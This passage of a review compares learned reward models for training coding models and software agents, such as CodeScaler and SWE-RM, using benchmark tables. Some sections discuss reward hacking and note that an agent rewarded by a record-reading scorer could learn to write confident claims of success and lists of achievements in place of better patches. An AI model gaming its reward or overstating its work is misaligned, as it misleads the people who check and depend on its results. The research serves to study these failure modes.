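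| 8B, tests | 23.60 | 32.00 | 76.01 | 16.43 | 37.01 |
| 8B, CodeScaler | 24.80 | 33.94 | 75.90 | 19.61 | 38.56 |
| 14B, before training | 21.37 | 26.25 | 71.09 | 8.45 | 31.79 |
| 14B, tests | 25.94 | 34.30 | 75.45 | 20.79 | 39.12 |
| 14B, CodeScaler | 27.55 | 39.33 | 81.61 | 24.89 | 43.35 |

Training on tests also produced most of the improvement over the starting models. For the 8B policy, CodeScaler's lead over tests is about 5 of the 239 CodeContests problems and 15 of the 467 Codeforces problems. Differences this small might change if the training runs were repeated.

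Zhu and colleagues attribute CodeScaler's lead to its denser signal, since its scores almost always vary within a group. The comparison may also favour CodeScaler because its training pairs contain test results from an earlier run on the same problems. A policy trained on its scores therefore benefits indirectly from that run as well as from its own.

### Easy and hard problems

The 8B results suggest that a learned score helps most on hard problems. The gain over tests is largest on Codeforces, where success rates are lowest, and vanishes on MBPP, where they are highest. The 14B policy doesn't fit this pattern, since its largest gain is on MBPP.

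The researchers repeated the comparison on KodCode and rStarCoder, two collections of synthetic problems whose tests come from language models. The table shows how many points CodeScaler gained or lost relative to tests in each of the six comparisons.

| Training problems | Policy | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | MBPP | Codeforces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepCoder | 8B | +1.2 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +3.2 |
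| DeepCoder | 14B | +1.6 | +5.0 | +6.2 | +4.1 |
| KodCode | 8B | +1.7 | +1.5 | +3.2 | +0.5 |
| KodCode | 14B | +1.7 | +0.6 | +3.5 | +1.1 |
| rStarCoder | 8B | +1.2 | +1.3 | −2.7 | +2.8 |
| rStarCoder | 14B | +0.3 | −0.6 | +4.8 | +4.3 |

CodeScaler's rewards beat test-based rewards on Codeforces in every comparison, so their advantage isn't confined to easy problems. But the 14B policy gained most on MBPP with all three collections, while the 8B policy's MBPP results ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 3.2. Policy size seems to matter as much as problem difficulty.

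These benchmarks differ in other ways besides difficulty. MBPP asks for short functions, and the CodeContests sample includes only that collection's easier problems. Unlike Ouyang and colleagues, the researchers didn't train separate policies on easy and hard problems, so the results don't show which training problems benefit most from a learned score.

### Two reward models that did worse

Other learned scorers did much worse than tests under the same conditions. The next table shows how well each scorer picks the best of eight programs and how well the 8B policy does after training on its scores. Both columns are averages over the four benchmarks, and a different model wrote the programs for the best-of-eight test.

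| Scorer | Best of eight | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SkyworkRM, 8B | 41.17 | 29.33 |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 40.48 | 33.19 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 38.16 | 35.40 |
| CodeScaler, 4B | 39.82 | 37.20 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 44.15 | 38.56 |

The smallest CodeScaler was worse than SkyworkRM and AceCodeRM at picking the best of eight programs, but it was a better training reward than either. A developer who used best-of-eight results to choose among the three would therefore have picked a worse training reward.

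The researchers also trained the 8B policy with SkyworkRM and AceCodeRM on a larger set, made up of DeepCoder's 24,000 problems and 20,000 new ones. Training with SkyworkRM collapsed, as answers quickly became much longer and their scores dropped rapidly. Because the scores fell, this looks more like unstable training than reward hacking. The best checkpoint before the collapse averaged 30.98%. With AceCodeRM, performance declined steadily, and the reported average was 32.43%. Both figures exceed the starting model's 24.96%, so the policies must have improved before they got worse.

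AceCodeRM had already given mixed results in its developers' experiments. In *AceCoder*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained it on the AceCode tasks that Ouyang's group later used. They first discarded any machine-generated tests that a stronger model's solution failed. Each training pair combined a program that passed over 80% of the tests with one whose pass rate was more than 40 percentage points lower but above zero.

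When Zeng, Jiang and colleagues used AceCodeRM to train a base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, its average score across several benchmarks rose from 44.4 to 49.1. Using tests as the reward instead raised it to 52.3. With the learned reward, the model's HumanEval score rose from 61.6 to 83.5, but its score on the harder LiveCodeBench fell from 28.7 to 25.7. They suspect reward hacking. With one instruction-tuned model, AceCodeRM did slightly better than tests, at 51.5 against 50.9.

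The choice of training pairs may explain part of this difference. Programs with a zero pass rate often had small syntax errors or missing packages, so the researchers left them out. AceCodeRM therefore had few chances to learn that such programs are bad, and a base model probably writes more of them.

### How much the syntax gate recovered

CodeScaler's syntax gate and score transformation can work with any learned scorer. In an ablation, Zhu and colleagues added both to SkyworkRM and trained the 8B policy on DeepCoder again.

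| Reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | MBPP | Codeforces | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SkyworkRM | 18.50 | 23.22 | 67.59 | 8.00 | 29.33 |
| SkyworkRM, gate and transformation | 20.74 | 27.45 | 69.79 | 10.00 | 32.00 |
| CodeScaler, gate and transformation | 24.80 | 33.94 | 75.90 | 19.61 | 38.56 |

SkyworkRM had trailed the tests by 7.7 points, and adding the gate and transformation recovered 2.7. Training the scorer on pairs of contest programs added 6.6 more. The improvement was greatest on Codeforces, where the gate and transformation added 2 points and training on the pairs added nearly 10. Checking syntax removes unusable answers, but on hard problems the scorer also has to recognise a correct algorithm.

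The ablation doesn't test the gate and the transformation separately, or CodeScaler without them. It shows that SkyworkRM had neither in the main comparison, and AceCodeRM probably didn't either, so some of CodeScaler's lead over both comes from these additions.

### Training without tests

Zhu and colleagues report that CodeScaler improved the 8B policy by 14.64 points "without requiring any test cases". In that run, training on 44,000 problems raised the average score from 24.96% to 39.60%. Training on DeepCoder's problems alone raised it to 38.56%, so the 20,000 problems that never had tests added only about 1 point. They raised the Codeforces score by 2.6 points and lowered the CodeContests score by 0.3.

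CodeScaler itself depends on tests, because its labels came from running programs on the 24,000 verified problems. The quality of those tests mattered. The researchers built a second scorer the same way from KodCode, whose synthetic tests are less reliable, and used both scorers to train the 8B policy on rStarCoder.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | Codeforces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
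| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 |
| Scorer built from KodCode | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 |
| Scorer built from DeepCoder | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 |

The KodCode scorer did worse than rStarCoder's synthetic tests on two of the three benchmarks. A dense score was therefore not enough to beat tests, and much of CodeScaler's advantage here came from the verified tests used to produce its labels. Synthetic tests often omit the most demanding inputs, so a program that is far too slow can pass and be labelled a good example.

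Stricter labels, however, did not help on every benchmark. The researchers also trained a version of CodeScaler that counted programs as good if they passed more than 70% of their tests. The resulting policy scored 4.8 points lower on MBPP but 1.1 higher on CodeContests and 1.8 higher on Codeforces, so the looser labels worked better for contest problems in this run. The researchers preferred the strict labels because the looser ones lowered the average score by 0.6 points.

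CodeScaler offers a way to reuse test results on problems that have no tests. It can also save time. Choosing among eight programs for each of 467 Codeforces problems took CodeScaler 146 seconds, while running eight tests on every program took 517 seconds and generating those tests took another 979.

### When the policy changes

As a policy trains, it eventually writes programs unlike those its scorer was trained on. To look for reward hacking, Zhu and colleagues extended the 8B run from 250 steps to 650. CodeScaler's score and the share of correct programs both kept rising, which is good evidence that training was still working. The 14B results are also encouraging, because CodeScaler was trained only on programs from an 8B policy. However, both policies belong to the same model family, and a policy trained for longer could still exploit CodeScaler's preference for long programs.

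Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, studied changes of this kind with a different sort of scorer, a language model that reasons about two to five programs and then picks the best one. They trained it on programs by smaller models, in lists where the incorrect ones passed no more than half of their tests. These are the results for the best version, which had 14 billion parameters:

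| Programs to choose from | Correct choices |
| --- | --- |
| Similar to those in training | 88.0% |
| By stronger models | 83.7% |
| Edited to make wrong code look better and correct code look worse | 83.7% |
| Wrong programs that pass 70–90% of their tests | 66.8% |
| Random choice | 32.1% |

Nearly correct programs hurt scoring far more than stronger authors or misleading edits did. As a policy improves during training, its failures are likely to get closer to correct, and so harder to score. CodeScaler may handle them better because it learned from programs written by a policy in training, and any program that failed even one test was labelled wrong.

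Venkatkrishna and colleagues argue that accuracy on pairs of programs only weakly predicts a scorer's value in practice, partly because it doesn't show how well the scorer will handle the programs a policy writes as it changes during training.

### Independent tests and rivals

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) comes closest to a replication. It compares CodeScaler with its own reward models and many others, testing how well they rank programs but not using them to train a policy. The table gives accuracy on pairs of correct and faulty programs in eight languages. For Python contest problems, it also gives accuracy on misleadingly edited programs and the correlation between scores and test results over 40 solutions per problem.

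| Reward model | Pairs in eight languages | Edited programs | Correlation with tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SkyworkRM, 8B | 87.3% | 57.7% | 0.39 |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 82.5% | 63.0% | −0.01 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 87.4% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| Themis-RM, 8B | 91.8% | 74.5% | 0.44 |
| Themis-RM, 32B | 94.3% | 83.0% | 0.50 |

CodeScaler is much harder to mislead than SkyworkRM, the model it started from, and somewhat better at ranking contest solutions. On a test covering a wider range of code, the two score almost the same. Paul and colleagues found that most reward models do noticeably worse on changes from real software projects than on contest programs. They trained Themis-RM on more than 350,000 pairs, including many such changes, and it scores highest on the broader test.

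*RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model for a different task: predicting, without running anything, whether a newly generated unit test will work and make a test suite more thorough. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) describes a September search for an open model that could score a program step by step as it is written. The search considered AceCodeRM, CodeScaler, Themis-RM and CodePRM, and none met the requirements.

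The Themis results also show that a reward model's ranking accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. SkyworkRM beat AceCodeRM on ordinary pairs and was far better at ranking contest solutions, where AceCodeRM did no better than chance. Yet when Zhu and colleagues trained policies on DeepCoder, the one trained with AceCodeRM outscored the one trained with SkyworkRM on all four benchmarks.

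## A learned reward model for software agents: SWE-RM

CodeScaler scores a short program from its text, but a software agent produces a much longer record. To fix an issue, it may open files, run commands, edit code and run its own tests over as many as a hundred turns, and the patch is only the last part of that record. In December 2025, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba's Qwen team introduced SWE-RM, a reward model that reads the whole record. Their paper also investigates why a scorer that is good at choosing patches can be a bad training reward.

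### How SWE-RM scores an attempt

The prompt contains the agent's record and its patch, and asks whether the agent resolved the user's request. The software then compares the probabilities that the model gives to YES and NO as the next token:

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If YES has a probability of 0.6 and NO has 0.2, the score is 0.75. Unlike NVIDIA's judge, the model doesn't need a reference patch.

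The design comes from *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The team trained a scorer on 2,636 attempts, half of them successful, and used it to choose one of 16 attempts at each issue. This raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues their agent resolved from 20.6% to 32.0%. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct on 42.8% of issues, so the scorer achieved about half of the possible gain.

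The developers trained SWE-RM on about 100,000 attempts by two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4. The labels came from tests, so any flaws in the tests also affect the scorer. To limit this, they dropped every issue that no attempt had solved, since such issues often have unfair tests or vague descriptions.

### Two scorers that choose equally well

The central experiment compares two early versions of the scorer, A and B. Both were about equally useful for best-of-N selection but had very different effects as rewards.

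| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training examples | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Successes to failures | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Source of the attempts | Qwen and Claude | Claude only |
| Task collections | several | one |
| Gain from best-of-N selection | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.095 higher than B's | – |
| Calibration error | about a third of B's | – |
| Reinforcement learning | steady improvement | unstable, then collapsed |

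Best-of-N selection depends only on which attempt comes top. Training uses every score. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at an issue, five of them correct, and two invented scorers rate them as follows:

| Attempts | Good scorer | Advantage | Bad scorer | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One correct | 0.9 | +1.25 | 0.9 | +2.33 |
| Four correct | 0.8 | +0.93 | 0.4 | −1.00 |
| Five wrong | 0.2 | −1.00 | 0.6 | +0.33 |

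Both scorers choose the same correct attempt. But training with the bad scorer makes four of the five correct attempts less likely and all five wrong ones more likely. Its AUC for this group is 0.20, because it scores the wrong attempt higher in 20 of the 25 pairs of correct and wrong attempts. A scorer could rank attempts this badly on some issues and still have a respectable AUC overall.

The developers conclude that a reward model needs a high AUC and good calibration as well as good best-of-N results. To measure calibration error, they sort the attempts into ten bands by score and find the gap in each band between the average score and the share of attempts that succeeded. If only 60% of attempts with scores around 0.9 are correct, the gap in that band is about 0.3. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more attempts.

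AUC matters because every misordered pair pushes the policy the wrong way. The case for calibration is weaker. A perfectly calibrated scorer doesn't always give the same update, on average, as the true outcomes, although an appendix to the paper argues that it does. If half of all attempts succeed, a scorer that gives every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the policy can't learn anything from it.

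Poor calibration can also be harmless. Yao, Zeng and colleagues show in *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) that adding the same amount to every score in a group doesn't affect training. If the good scorer's ratings all fell by 0.1, its calibration would change but the advantages would stay the same. Halving every score wouldn't matter either if the trainer divides by the standard deviation. Calibration errors matter when they differ between attempts at the same issue, or when developers add the score to another reward, because the score's scale then affects its weight in the total.

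Scorer A was better on both AUC and calibration, so the experiment can't show which one made the difference. It does show that scorers with similar best-of-N results can differ greatly in how well they work as rewards, which fits the results of CodeScaler and its rivals.

### What improved the scorer

More training data gave the clearest improvement. The calibration error was 0.481 with 500 examples, about seven times the error with 100,000. Scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes chose worse patches when they had more to choose from, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong attempt that the scorer rates above all the correct ones. Best-of-N results improved little beyond 25,000 examples, but the gap between the scores of correct and wrong attempts kept growing.

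The developers also varied the ratio of successes to failures while keeping the amount of data fixed. These are the results on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, the stronger of the two Qwen models:

| Successes to failures | AUC | Calibration error | Best of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
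| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

SWE-RM uses a ratio of 2:1, which had the best AUC and calibration. A developer looking only at best-of-32 results would have chosen 1:4, the ratio used for scorer B.

The large differences in calibration may arise because Qwen3-Coder-Max solves 67% of these issues in one attempt, and a scorer trained mostly on failures will tend to rate its attempts too low. If the scorer underrates them all by a similar amount, the error largely cancels when attempts are compared within a group. The calibration column may therefore make the ratio look more important for training than it is.

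Mixing attempts by Qwen and Claude raised AUC by about 0.02 over using either source alone. Pan and colleagues had found a larger benefit from mixing sources in best-of-8 selection. Their scorer reached about 27% when trained on attempts by their own agent, GPT-4o and Claude, but levelled off near 22% with only the GPT-4o and Claude attempts.

The scorer's context length also matters. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the attempts, and best-of-32 selection solved 67.4% of issues. With 256,000 tokens, it could score every attempt, and selection solved 74.4% of issues.

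### Why AUC figures are hard to compare

The developers compared the final SWE-RM with two earlier scorers on attempts by the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which solves 51.6% of issues in one attempt.

| Scorer | AUC | Calibration error | Best of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% |
| DeepSWE | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% |

SWE-RM's AUC is only 0.007 higher than the SWE-Gym scorer's, yet using it solves 10.8 percentage points more issues. Part of the reason may be that the SWE-Gym scorer can read only 32,000 tokens. The AUC also pools 16,000 attempts at 500 issues, so, as with similarity scores, a scorer can inflate it just by giving higher scores to attempts at easy issues.

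AUC also depends on the attempts in the test. The SWE-Gym and DeepSWE scorers both had lower AUCs, 0.610 and 0.667, when Zeng and colleagues tested them for Dockerless on a different set of attempts at SWE-bench Verified issues. A developer therefore can't take a safe minimum AUC from one study and apply it in another.

### Adding the score to the test result

For the main training experiment, the developers started with a fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and sampled 16 attempts per issue. Their best reward added SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, to a value based on the outcome:

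| Outcome | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Passes the tests | 1 + score |
| Finishes but fails | score |
| Doesn't finish | score − 0.5 |

An attempt that passes always gets at least as much reward as one that fails, and the score separates attempts with the same outcome. This can make up for a misleading scorer. With the bad scorer from the example, the correct attempts would now get 1.9 or 1.4 and the wrong ones 0.6. The mean would be 1.05, so every correct attempt would have a positive advantage.

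The model trained on this combination solved 54.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the model trained on tests alone. The 3-point gain that the paper's abstract credits to SWE-RM therefore comes from combining its score with tests. When the score was the only reward, the model improved faster at first but made less progress later, probably because some of the scores were wrong. The table shows the results on four other benchmarks.

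| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated scorer | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests alone on these four benchmarks, and the combination did best on each. The 3-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is not conclusive by itself, because the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 2.1 points, given the typical variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The results on the other benchmarks make luck in evaluation a less likely explanation, but they come from the same trained models, so they can't rule out luck in training.

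The poorly calibrated scorer did far worse than tests on every benchmark, although its best-of-N results were comparable to SWE-RM's. It was trained on only 5,000 attempts, all by Claude, and its AUC was also lower. As with scorers A and B, calibration may not have been the main problem.

### Scoring the agent's account of its work

A scorer that reads the whole record also reads the agent's comments on its own work. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested how much a similar scorer relied on material outside the patch. Their agent solved 34.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. Using the scorer to choose among 26 attempts raised this to 42.8% when it read the whole record, but only to 37.6% when they trained it on patches alone. More than half of the gain therefore depended on material outside the patch.

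Some of that material is good evidence, such as the output of a test the agent ran. But in the SWE-RM paper's example of a wrong patch that the scorer accepted, the two passages that received the most attention inside the network were the agent's announcement that the fix worked and a closing list of achievements, which included handling edge cases. This is only one example, and attention weights don't prove what caused the verdict. Still, a policy rewarded by such a scorer could learn to write more confident summaries, which is much easier than writing better patches. The paper doesn't report whether this happened in training.

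Tests and scorers also complemented each other in R2E-Gym. Selecting patches with model-written tests solved 43.7% of issues, about the same as selecting them with the scorer. For most issues, fewer than a fifth of those tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked wrong ones. R2E-Gym therefore shortlisted patches with the scorer, ranked the shortlist by tests passed and broke ties by score, which raised the result to 51.0%.

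Some later systems hide the agent's comments from the scorer. *BOOSTAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that sees only the patch and not the issue, so it can't improve its accuracy by favouring patches for easy issues. It is trained to produce both accurate absolute scores and correct rankings. The trained repair model reached 40.7% on SWE-bench Verified, 22.9 points above the base model, although part of that gain came from earlier fine-tuning on working solutions. However, a scorer that doesn't see the issue can't check whether a sensible patch fixes the right problem.

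### Checklists and written verdicts

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) also score only the patch, but they give the scorer a rubric to check it against. An agent first explores the project and writes the rubric for the issue. Its items cover which code should change, what the issue requires, whether the patch weakens any tests, and how the program should behave when it runs. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3. A language model then marks each item as met or not, and the score is the total weight of the items met divided by the total weight of all items. If a patch meets two items of weight 3 and misses one of weight 2, it scores 6/8, or 0.75.

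The scores predicted test results with an AUC of 0.886. Using them to choose among 16 patches solved 54.2% of issues for one coding model, compared with 50.2% when a language model judged each patch without a checklist. The researchers also had a model review patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. It classified 54% of the failed checklist items as useful, such as those that identified a missed edge case, and most of the rest as redundant or too prescriptive. The study used the scores only to choose patches, not for training.

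Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a scorer on 24 behavioural features, the same for every task, and on signs of success from real use, where test results are rare. On the attempts where selection could make a difference, using the scorer to pick the best of eight gave results 15.9 points above random choice. But when Yao, Zeng and colleagues gave the same features to a language model without the trained scorer, its choices for two newer agents were slightly worse than random.

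Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, instead trained a 30-billion-parameter model to explain its verdict, analysing an agent's record before answering YES or NO. Training raised its accuracy from 57% to 78%, but always answering YES would have scored 66%, because 66% of the attempts in the test set were successful. The trained model recognised only 64% of the failed attempts, so as a reward it would give full marks to the other 36%. Hu and Chong leave that use to future work.

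*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) uses critics to guide agents while they work, which raised the success rates of six agents by 5.6 to 16.0 points.

### Newer agents

A scorer trained on one generation of agents may be less useful for the next. In September 2026, Yao, Zeng and colleagues tested SWE-RM on eight attempts per issue by two newer models, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Qwen 3.6 27B.

| How the attempt was chosen | Nemotron | Qwen |
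| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| By SWE-RM | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| Perfectly | 76.2% | 78.6% |

SWE-RM added about 3 points, roughly a fifth of the possible gain. On 18% of issues, two or more attempts tied for the highest score. The researchers suggest that the new agents' records differ too much from those in SWE-RM's training data. *The Verification Horizon* argues more generally that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves, so developers have to keep updating the scorer.

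The same study trained a 9-billion-parameter model with checklists instead of tests. Each attempt was stopped after 40 turns, and a language model scored the unfinished work. The trained model solved 51.6% of unseen issues, up from 44.5% before training. A model trained on full attempts and test results solved 49.7%. The checklists still depended on tests, because GPT-5.6 Sol had written them by comparing earlier successes and failures on the same training tasks.

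On pairs of one successful and one failed attempt, the checklist scores agreed with test results only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random scoring. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable because the scorer's input excludes anything an agent does after turn 40. Rewarding good early work may also help even when the attempt later fails, which is another reason not to judge a reward by agreement alone. The trainer skipped groups whose attempts looked too similar to rank, which kept it from magnifying tiny differences in score.

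### Easy and hard issues

The SWE-RM paper doesn't report training results by issue difficulty. Reading longer records probably helps most on hard issues, which tend to take agents more turns. The combined reward should also matter most when all 16 attempts fail or all 16 pass, because almost all the differences in reward between attempts then come from SWE-RM's score.

However, there is little reason to trust that score on the hardest issues. SWE-RM's developers excluded issues from its training data if every attempt at them failed. They also excluded issues that were too easy or too hard from the reinforcement learning, so the 3-point gain comes mostly from issues of medium difficulty, where tests and scores could be used together.
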